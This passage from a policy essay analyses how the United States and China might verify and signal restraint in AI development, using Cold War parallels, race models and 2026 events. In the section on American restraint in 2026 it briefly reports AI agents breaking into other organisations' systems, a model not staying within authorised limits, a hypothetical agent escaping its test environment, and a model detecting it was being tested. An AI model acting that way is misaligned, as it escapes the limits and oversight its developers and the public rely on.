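Even the agreed estimate was somewhat high. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the Soviet total in 1961 at four missiles, against 40 American ones. But the new forecast was far better than the old ones. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number of operational launchers in October 1963 at 105 to 120, which was within the agreed range for that summer and less than half of what the Air Force had predicted.

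The analysts still had other fears after the correction. They were now more confident that the Soviets had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. They still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and thought that Moscow could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. Since the American build-up continued for four years after the correction, fear of a missile gap can't have been its only cause. The analysts could use the photographs to count existing Soviet missiles, but not to tell how many the Soviets would want. They did expect to notice a large construction programme before its missiles were ready.

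Washington had to collect this information itself. Moscow could have shown that it had only a few missiles, but it preferred the prestige of seeming to have hundreds. Its boasts helped provoke an American build-up that left the Soviet Union far behind. A Chinese or American company that exaggerates its progress toward superintelligence could provoke a similar reaction.

### Changing a belief and narrowing a range

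Information about a hidden project can make the project seem less likely to exist or lower the estimate of how large it could be. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is running a hidden project. If the rival declares that it has nothing to hide, the government's estimate stays at 30%, because a rival with a hidden project would make the same declaration as one without.

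Now suppose that the government monitors its rivals with a method that catches half of all hidden projects and wrongly accuses 5% of honest rivals. Of the 300 cheats, 150 get a clear result, and so do 665 of the 700 honest rivals. A rival with a clear result therefore has a 150 in 815 chance of being a cheat, or about 18%. In general, if h is the starting belief, c the share of hidden projects that monitoring catches and f the rate of false alarms, the belief after a clear result is:

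h(1 − c) ÷ [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

| Information | Belief after a clear result | Belief after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration that a cheat would also make | 30% | Not applicable |
| Monitoring that catches half of hidden projects | 18% | 81% |
| Monitoring that catches 90% | 4% | 89% |

The officials in the earlier example prepared for a hidden project whenever they put its probability above 5%. A clear result from the weaker monitoring would reassure them without changing what they did, while one from the stronger monitoring would let them stop preparing. If a second method were as good as the weaker one but had different blind spots, a clear result from it would lower their estimate from 18% to about 11%, still above their threshold.

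A military planner may care more about how large a hidden project could be than about how likely it is. Suppose the rival owns between 1 million and 3 million AI chips, and in principle all of them could be in secret sites. Inspectors then verify that 1.2 million chips are in declared use. The largest possible hidden stock falls from 3 million to 1.8 million. The planner can rely on this limit whether or not the rival is honest, as long as the inspectors make sure the declared chips stay where they are.

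The remaining 1.8 million chips, if they were H100-class, could still complete a run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, six times a cap of 10^27. If factory and import records showed that the rival owned at most 1.4 million chips, the hidden stock could be no larger than 200,000, too few to break that cap in 100 days. A better count of all the rival's chips can therefore be more useful than further inspections of declared sites. The count can also be unwelcome, since the rival now has at least 1.2 million chips rather than the 1 million the planner had thought possible.

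In 1961, American analysts gave their ICBM estimate as a range of this kind. The upper figure of 25 launchers allowed for complexes they might have missed. The analysts could set it that low because they had searched most of the likely places and had a better idea of what a missile site looked like.

### How knowledge of a close race can raise the risk

Governments also worry about rivals' projects that aren't secret, and better information about those can be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how this can happen in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models competitors who cut corners on safety to finish first. Emery-Xu and colleagues later built a more general version of the model for two states.

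In that version, each state has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner uses the technology, which causes a disaster for both states with probability 1 − s. If there is a disaster, both states get 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. When η is close to 1, losing the race is almost as bad as a disaster.

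Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the state with the better performance always wins. Under that assumption, the winner's level of safety depends on what the two states know, up to a maximum of 1:

- If each state knows both capabilities, s = (x − y) ÷ η, where x is the leader's capability and y is the laggard's.
- If each state knows only its own capability, s = x ÷ (1 + η).

In the first case, the leader adds safety until just before the laggard could overtake it, so a small lead allows very little safety. In the second case, a highly capable state expects to be ahead and takes some care, but it can't adjust to its rival's true position. The table applies the two formulas with an enmity of 0.9.

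| Leader's and laggard's capabilities | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 47% | 11% |

Disclosure nearly doubles the risk when the two states are close and cuts it by about three-quarters when they are far apart. Armstrong and his co-authors found that disclosure makes the race riskier on average if enmity is high.

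Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, the chance that state i beats state j depends on their performances, k, and on a number m that they call decisiveness:

e^(m × k_i) ÷ (e^(m × k_i) + e^(m × k_j))

When m is 1, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time, so it has little reason to give up safety for that lead. When m is 50, the same lead gives it a 99% chance of winning. In the plotted example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer if m is below 6 and more dangerous if m is above 6. At 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When neither state knows even its own capability, the race is at least as safe as when each knows only its own, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help.

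The effect of disclosing capabilities therefore depends on how much a small lead would affect the final outcome. Among ordinary commercial models, a company that falls behind can usually catch up with a later release, which suggests that a small lead matters little. In the winner-take-all race to superintelligence that some American officials fear, a small lead would be highly decisive. People who believe in that race should be the most cautious about publishing exact measurements of who is ahead, although they may also be the most eager to know.

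In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises if the loser's tests are also dangerous, because each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but controls only part of the danger. American and Chinese companies both release models, so this version probably fits AI better.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close contest, and Washington sped up its own satellite programme. Most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and have accepted a treaty that forbids them to catch up. The missile gap is the example of a large gap under secrecy, in which Americans thought they were far behind, couldn't be sure, and raced. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if Moscow had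 proved its claims. This seems doubtful, since a proven lead in ICBMs would have frightened Washington even more than a proven lead in satellites did.

There are other reasons to doubt that a country will relax once it knows it is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and co-authors, which found that a larger gap makes a race more dangerous if the rivals are very hostile. In a preregistered experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk, and falling behind pushed them toward unsafe choices. Volunteers aren't governments, but Chinese officials who learned the true size of an American lead could well react the same way. The leader may have to offer something in return for the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact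 in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries, though when the prize is large, whether this works depends on the size of the gap.

Proof that a technology is possible can also start a race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause rational in more situations, because neither country is sure a sprint would succeed. The history of the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. Once American and British officials became confident that a bomb would work, they spent heavily on the project, and secrecy increased.

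### When a rival can act on what it learns

In the models above, each state chooses its level of safety once. It can use information to decide how hard to compete, but it can't watch its rival hold back and then do the same. Openness looks better in two recent models that allow this response.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies in *Racing to Ruin*, but think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Each company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Further development brings a growing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Either company can stop developing for good at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point.

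If the news travels slowly, the company that stops first falls behind while its rival continues to create danger. In one of the paper's numerical examples, when the news takes more than 15 units of time on average, both companies may race until a disaster happens, because neither gains by stopping alone.

Faster news doesn't always help if each company suspects that the other will never stop. In another example, each sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The result depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive:

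- With an average delay of 2.3 to 4 units, the companies may agree to stop at the same moment, though they may also race.
- With a delay between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Neither stops, and they race until disaster.
- With a shorter delay, it becomes worth stopping first, because a willing rival will soon see it and follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo a joint halt by tempting both sides to wait and see. The exact figures come from invented payoffs, but American and Chinese officials could face the same temptation.

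In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. A company sees a rival's new AI model only when the rival releases it. If safety research moves half as fast as unrestrained development, a company that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. When the danger is low, the companies race however open they are. When it is high, they can hold back even if releases come long after the work. In between, they can hold back only if the delay between work and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. However short it is, the companies may still all race, so openness doesn't guarantee restraint.

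These results are consistent with those of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Knowing a rival's capabilities is most useful when both sides have agreed to hold back and each will respond if the other breaks the agreement. Without such an agreement, it mainly shows how close the race is. The United States and China have no agreement to limit development, so for now exchanging exact capability scores could do more harm than good.

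### False reassurance

A clear result can also make a government too relaxed. When monitoring that catches half of hidden projects finds nothing, there is still an 18% chance that one exists. If the officials in the earlier example took "clear" to mean "safe" and stopped preparing, they would save 1 but face an expected loss of about 3.7.

The danger might be higher still, because a cheat can study the inspectors' methods. A method that caught half of past projects might catch only 10% of those designed to evade it. A clear result would then lower the estimated chance of a hidden project from 30% to only 29%, but a government that still trusted the old success rate would put it at 18%.

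South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, although the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a case in which secrecy prevented a race, since rivals didn't know how far behind they were. But other governments also didn't know how many bombs South Africa had.

With AI, the most likely source of false reassurance may be a company's public models. Chinese and American companies could both be keeping much stronger models for their own use, so comparing released models shows only the minimum each country can do. If a Chinese company's best released model is a year behind the leading American ones, Washington may conclude that the company is a year behind, even if it has a much stronger model in private.

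A clear result about one rival gives a government no information about the others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most were presumably small, but Washington wouldn't learn about those in other countries by inspecting China's.

### When a declaration is also a list of targets

Some strategists would rely on threats more than reassurance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they compare to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear deterrence of the Cold War. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by cyberattack. If each country expects its rival to sabotage any project that threatens the balance of power, neither has much reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues deny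 that they are calling for attacks. They say this deterrence may soon exist whether or not anyone wants it, and that governments should try to make it stable.

Deterrence of this kind needs a lot of information. Each country has to know whether its rival is building something dangerous and where, or it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A list of clusters exchanged to reassure the other side would help with both, but a planner could also use it to choose targets.

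The extra danger is small for the largest data centres, which satellites can already find. It is greater for smaller or military sites, and for details such as which buildings hold the chips or supply the power. A government that fears an attack has good reason to leave such sites off its list, scatter its chips or put them underground. Each step makes inspection harder and the other side more suspicious. The threat of sabotage could therefore discourage the disclosures it depends on.

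False alarms are a further problem, and they make up a larger share of all alarms as relations improve and hidden projects become rarer. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 rivals have a hidden project. Monitoring that catches half of them and wrongly accuses 5% of honest rivals would produce 25 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. A government that sabotaged its rival after every alarm would hit an honest country about two-thirds of the time. Even an attack on a real violator could lead to retaliation. Alarms should therefore lead to questions and inspections first, but a country that believes its rival is close to winning may think it doesn't have time for them.

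### What to share and what to keep vague

Evidence that a rival has no secret project is probably the most calming information a government can receive, because it removes a reason to prepare for the worst. The evidence has to come from checks that a cheating rival would probably fail. Knowing the maximum number of chips a rival could be hiding also helps, even when nobody can rule out a secret project.

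Sharing information about safety practices is less risky than sharing information about performance. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that states are often reluctant to reveal their capabilities, but that safety and performance are separate lines of research. For example, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure. A government can explain how its companies test for such refusals without revealing how capable their models are. A government that learns its rival takes safety seriously also has less reason to fear that the rival will cause a disaster by accident.

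Shoker and colleagues also recommend sharing incident reports, as people in aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity already do. These reports warn the other side about dangers it may also face, but they can disclose capabilities too. If one side reports that an AI agent escaped from its test environment, the other learns that the agent was able to, and a detailed account could teach others how to repeat the attack. The first notice could include what went wrong and who is at risk, but leave out the method.

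Exact measurements of a narrow lead are the most likely to make a race worse, because they show the leader that it could lose its lead by slowing down and the laggard that it might catch up with a little more effort. Evidence that a government has decided to race could be just as harmful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A public demonstration that some decisive capability is within reach might have a similar effect.

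Governments could lower this risk by reporting in broad categories. A declaration could state that a training run used more than 10^26 FLOP without giving the exact amount or any test scores. This would work less well at a threshold that only the strongest models reach, because the first declaration above it would reveal a new leader. The governments could delay such declarations by several months, but a cheat would then have that much longer before anyone could respond. An inspection body that both countries trusted could receive the details at once and tell each government only whether the other had broken a rule. Until such a body exists, it is safer for the two countries to exchange safety practices, incident reports and lists of large clusters than detailed accounts of their best models.

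## Can one side's restraint be made believable to the other?

A list of clusters shows what a rival has built, but not whether it would hold back if it had a chance to win. A government can try to convince its rival that it would hold back by holding back first. Political scientists call this reassurance, and *US-China Reassurance* (He, 2025) treats it as a complement to military deterrence. Reassurance is difficult because a country planning to cheat also wants to look peaceful.

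### What makes a concession informative

A promise is easy to make, so honest and dishonest states both make it. A costly signal is an action that a state with hostile plans would lose too much by imitating. Kydd (2000) models these signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* and finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. A concession therefore has to be large enough to deter a dishonest state from imitating it, but small enough that an honest state could survive if the other side exploited it.

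To illustrate this with the payoffs from the earlier games, suppose the two countries play in two steps, choosing at the same time in each. The first step covers a share *a* of the stakes, and the second covers the rest. Restraint is worth 4 to a state if its rival also restrains and 0 if its rival races. Racing is worth 2 if both race. If only one state races, racing is worth 5 to it if it is hostile but only 3 if it is trustworthy. A trustworthy state restrains in the first step, and restrains in the second only if its rival restrained in the first. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is trustworthy.

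- A hostile state expects 2 + 3ap if it races at once. If it restrains first and cheats later, it expects p(5 − a) + 2(1 − p)(1 − a). Pretending stops being worthwhile when a reaches 3p ÷ (2 + 2p).
- A trustworthy state expects 4p + 2(1 − p)(1 − a) from restraint and 2 + ap from racing. It will take the risk if a is no more than 2p ÷ (2 − p).

| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | Smallest first step that a cheat would refuse | Largest first step that an honest state would risk |
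|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% of the stakes | 22% |
| 40% | 43% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 86% |

In the earlier one-step game, a trustworthy country had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival was trustworthy too before it would cooperate. If it can begin with a well-chosen first step, 29% confidence is enough. Below that level, any concession large enough to be informative is too dangerous to make. The payoffs are invented, but the results suggest why token gestures don't persuade rivals and why very suspicious governments may never begin to cooperate.

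Some scholars, known as offensive realists, think this is normal because governments have to assume the worst about each other. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts. Kydd applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who offered the West a series of concessions at the end of the Cold War.

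Public statements may also offer some reassurance. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others just by keeping up a cooperative public line, because hiding a hostile policy behind one is burdensome. Trump has not kept up such a line on AI. Beijing mostly has, but concealment is presumably less burdensome for a government that controls its press, so its friendly statements are weaker evidence than the same statements from Washington would be.

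### Osgood's small steps

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more gradual method called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small unilateral concession in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, and invites the rival to reciprocate, but does not make the concession conditional on this. It carries out the concession on schedule, in a way the rival can check. If the rival reciprocates, the state makes a larger concession next. Throughout the process, the state keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and resists any attempt to exploit its restraint.

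Osgood's method of small steps lets a state stop early if its rival exploits its restraint, which one large concession does not. But a patient cheat can match the small steps and wait to exploit a bigger one. The method therefore suits rivals who both want to slow down but don't believe each other, and offers less protection against a government that is already determined to win.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

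On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that it would not be the first to resume. He also said that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. On 2 July, Khrushchev offered a ban that left out underground tests. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

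The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these events "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article and treated them as a test of ideas like Osgood's. It is hard to know how much the halt contributed, because several other things could explain why Moscow accepted a limited ban after rejecting a similar one in August 1962. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments that October. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China. Leaving out underground tests also removed a long dispute about inspections, and Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke.

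The halt also required little sacrifice from the United States, which had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962 and went on testing underground. Kennedy did take a political risk, because the Soviet Union had ended an earlier informal moratorium in 1961 with a large series of tests, and he would have looked naive if it had done so again.

By Kydd's standard this was a weak signal, but the promise came from the head of government, and the Soviets could check it without an inspector in the country. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the treaty likewise banned only the tests that others could detect from a distance. The halt probably didn't change Khrushchev's mind about a ban, but it may have helped him act on a decision he was already close to making.

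### American restraint in 2026

American companies held back several times in 2026, mostly after their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused more training and tool use for its most capable models and promised to resume only once confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks on which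 a model practises) for several weeks.

In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of automated AI development. It did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws went further and told the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

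In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the first.

A planner in Beijing could ask four questions about each of these steps:

| Step | What did it cost? | Could Beijing see it? | Was it federal policy? | Is it reversible? |
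|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses | Weeks of training on its best models | Only through OpenAI's statements | No | Yes, training resumed |
| OpenAI's September pause and shelved release | A delayed flagship product | The missing product, but not the idle chips | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's paused environments | Weeks of some training | Only through Anthropic's statements | No | Yes |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Almost nothing | Yes | No | Nothing to reverse |
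| Amodei's essay | Some access to trade secrets | The essay, but not the evaluators' work | No | Yes |

None of these steps comes close to Kydd's standard. Two weeks is about 4% of a one-year lead, while the smallest informative concession in the earlier example was 25% of the stakes. A company determined to beat China would also have paused, because a model that attacks other people's computers is a danger to its owner. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls OpenAI's decision to pause expensive and admirable, but adds that the company later released Astra although outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe. In about half of their tests, the model detected that it was being tested.

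Amodei's proposal would not require the United States to give up anything to China. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Kumari notes in *AI slow down* (2026) that Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead even as they slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that American pacing would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal. That gives Washington a good reason to adopt the policy, but it also makes the policy less reassuring to China, because a government that wanted only to stay ahead could adopt it for the same reason.

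It would also be hard to tell whether anyone was keeping to the policy. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. Kennedy's promise was clear because one atmospheric explosion would have broken it. A company that claims to be "pacing" could train almost anything and still say it would otherwise have gone faster.

The embedded evaluators could eventually help with this. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), they had begun work at Anthropic by November. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Chinese officials would also have to believe American evaluators hired to watch American companies.

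The US government has held models back too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These delays were visible, costly and clearly imposed by the state. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so Beijing had little reason to see the delays as restraint toward China.

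### How Beijing responded

Chinese officials responded mainly to the parts of Amodei's essay about China. He had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and called for continued limits on chip sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that on 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and that all parties should work together. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* wrongly attributes that phrase to Xi, but the editorial is weaker evidence of what Xi thinks than his own words would be.

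Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Beijing's obvious question for Washington is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to chips. Kydd's model helps explain the problem. If a country offers restraint and tightens restrictions on its rival's supplies in the same week, the restrictions require the greater sacrifice, so the rival learns more from them than from the offer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States won the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A cautious Chinese planner would have to prepare for that possibility, however sincerely Amodei wants to slow down.

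Chinese scholars are more open to cooperation, though they don't treat pauses by American companies as concessions. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University urges Washington to stop treating China only as a strategic rival in AI. Her colleague Sun Chenghao expects little openness about nuclear and other strategic systems because trust is low and verification is hard. He recommends starting with less sensitive risks, so that the two countries come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers".

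The pauses may have revealed more about the technology than about American intentions, since a company that gives up weeks of work on its best product evidently thinks the danger is real. This could matter because, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a trailing country that keeps racing while the leader pauses will stop if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. The New Indian Express applies this finding to Amodei's essay, in which it counts three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

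There is a little evidence of such fear in China. The Los Angeles Times reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. He may have meant different dangers from the ones that worry Amodei.

### Weakness, profit or policy?

Critics doubt that a company's restraint shows anything beyond its own interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The New Indian Express puts the expected value of that listing above $2 trillion. Trump also suspected a hidden motive and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

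A pause is real even if its motives are mixed. If OpenAI's chips stopped training a model for two weeks, the model was delayed by two weeks whatever the reason. But motive matters for predicting the next decision, and a company that paused because of an embarrassing accident may not pause again when a rival is close behind. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility in 2025, when it updated its safety framework to allow looser requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' shared view that none of them can risk slowing down alone.

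A pause can also look like weakness. He warns that a rival may see reassurance that way and that voters at home may see it as appeasement. A Chinese official could conclude from OpenAI's pauses that American companies had lost control of their products and that this was a good time to catch up. The risk of this misreading is greatest when a company pauses without explaining why, or when its government seems embarrassed by the decision.

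The critics are right that no company can commit the United States. Trump publicly rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei proposed one, so Beijing had a direct statement of national policy that contradicted the essay. A federal law requiring pauses under stated conditions would be much better evidence of American restraint. So would the antitrust waiver Amodei wants, which would allow American companies to agree on limits, because only the government can grant it.

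Markets could also make a leader's word more credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which companies under intense competition make expensive changes because they expect two governments to cooperate. A leader who means to cooperate can then reveal this by saying so. For example, if American AI companies cancelled chip orders because they expected a compute cap, Beijing would learn more from the cancellations than from a two-week pause. Public opinion might help a policy last. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast.

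### Chinese signals

Washington has similar reasons to doubt Chinese signals. Chinese companies often release the weights of their models, and Xi presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. A release is visible and can't be undone, but it isn't restraint, because it gives everyone a capable model whose safeguards they can remove. It also wins customers from American companies that charge more.

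Published safety frameworks are closer to restraint. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier risks, with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A developer gives up little by publishing a framework, so the framework is evidence of restraint only when the developer holds back a profitable model because of it. American frameworks have the same weakness. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

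China has also proposed international institutions, including a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang suggested in July 2025. Xiao cites China's many governance initiatives as evidence of its openness to dialogue, but a country that wanted more influence over AI rules would make the same proposals. The Trump administration, which opposes "globalist regulation", has no reason to treat them as concessions.

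American agencies have paid more attention to what Chinese companies do. In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Even if the ministry is right, the accusation makes it harder for American officials to argue that Chinese safety documents are sincere.

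China's biggest sacrifice of the year may have been Beijing's limit on imports of Nvidia's H200, which kept hundreds of thousands of chips from Chinese companies. Hardly anyone in Washington sees it as restraint, because a government preparing to compete for years using domestic chips would do the same. Even a large, visible concession isn't evidence of restraint if hostile plans would explain it equally well.

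### "We will hold if you hold"

Kennedy's promise was conditional, which limited the risk of making it. The AI companies' promises mostly lack such a condition or have the wrong one. Under its framework, OpenAI can loosen its rules if a rival does, but it doesn't offer to tighten them if a rival tightens its own. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but that depends on Anthropic's own judgment, not on what China does. The blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, which would show whether he objects to any pause or only to pausing alone.

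A conditional commitment between two governments would have to specify what each will not do, for how long, and what evidence would release the other from its commitment. For example, both might bar training runs above 10^27 FLOP for six months, with an option to renew.

- Washington might be released if it found an undeclared Chinese site drawing hundreds of megawatts and Beijing refused to explain it, or if a Chinese model proved far stronger than its declared compute could account for.
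- Beijing might be released if an American company announced or released a model above the limit, or if a president or court suspended the rule. It would probably also want to be released if Washington tightened chip controls, which American negotiators would resist.

Since suspicions are often wrong, neither side should be free to resume restricted work at the first suspicion of a violation. A 30-day consultation period would give the accused government time to respond, but it would also give a government that is cheating another month to continue.

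The risk a country takes by restraining itself depends mostly on how quickly it would notice a violation by the other side. If detection took three months and consultation took another month, an honest country would lose about four months, whether it had promised restraint for six months or six years. A country with a one-year lead could absorb that loss, but a country already behind would fall further back. The United States is therefore better placed to go first, although its leaders cite their lead as a reason not to.

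An identical promise from China might be worth little if its companies couldn't yet manage such a run, so the two concessions may have to differ. In return for an American limit on training, China could let inspectors count the chips at its largest sites or hold back the weights of models with dangerous hacking abilities. He recommends answering one tangible step with another and moving gradually from single actions to shared rules. Amodei's own list of possible agreements with China starts with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ends with a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. A bioweapons ban would be the easiest to accept but would reveal little about whether either country is willing to give up an advantage.

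There is also disagreement about whether checks or a slowdown should come first. Amodei stresses how hard it would be to verify China's compliance, which suggests checks before concessions. The Korea Times calls for an immediate slowdown to allow time to build the checks. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither government will stop if each waits for proof that the other has stopped.

Kennedy avoided this problem because neither superpower was testing in the atmosphere when he spoke, so nobody had to stop first. Washington and Beijing could likewise start with a size of training run that neither has attempted. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take about 2.9 million H100-class chips for 100 days, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. The two countries would give up almost nothing today by promising not to exceed that, and the promise would prove very little. American companies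 would probably reach the limit years before Chinese ones, and Beijing would learn more from whether Washington enforced it.

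## What does the record of agreements between rivals show?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to a limit that required them to give up little. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty banned underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. It is the closest parallel to a compute threshold because each side had to estimate from a distance whether the other had exceeded a numerical limit. For most of the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, mainly because they overestimated the size of Soviet tests.

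### Choosing 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. They couldn't agree on limits for missiles and wanted another agreement to sign at their summit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended limiting underground nuclear tests to 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger then insisted on at least 150, and the Americans raised their offer before the Soviets had replied. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The Americans probably chose 150 because it interfered least with their weapons programme.

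The limit took effect only on 31 March 1976, so both countries had almost two years to finish their larger tests. The director of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later testified that tests just before the deadline had supplied enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles. He assumed the Soviets had done the same.

Designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. An agreement on compute would need a similar allowance, since a developer's estimate of compute can also be wrong by tens of percent.

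A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to single explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. In its account of the treaty, the U.S. Department of State notes that a peaceful nuclear device and a weapon use essentially the same technology. The negotiators therefore limited both. A compute threshold would likewise apply to a training run regardless of its purpose.

### Estimating a yield from seismic waves

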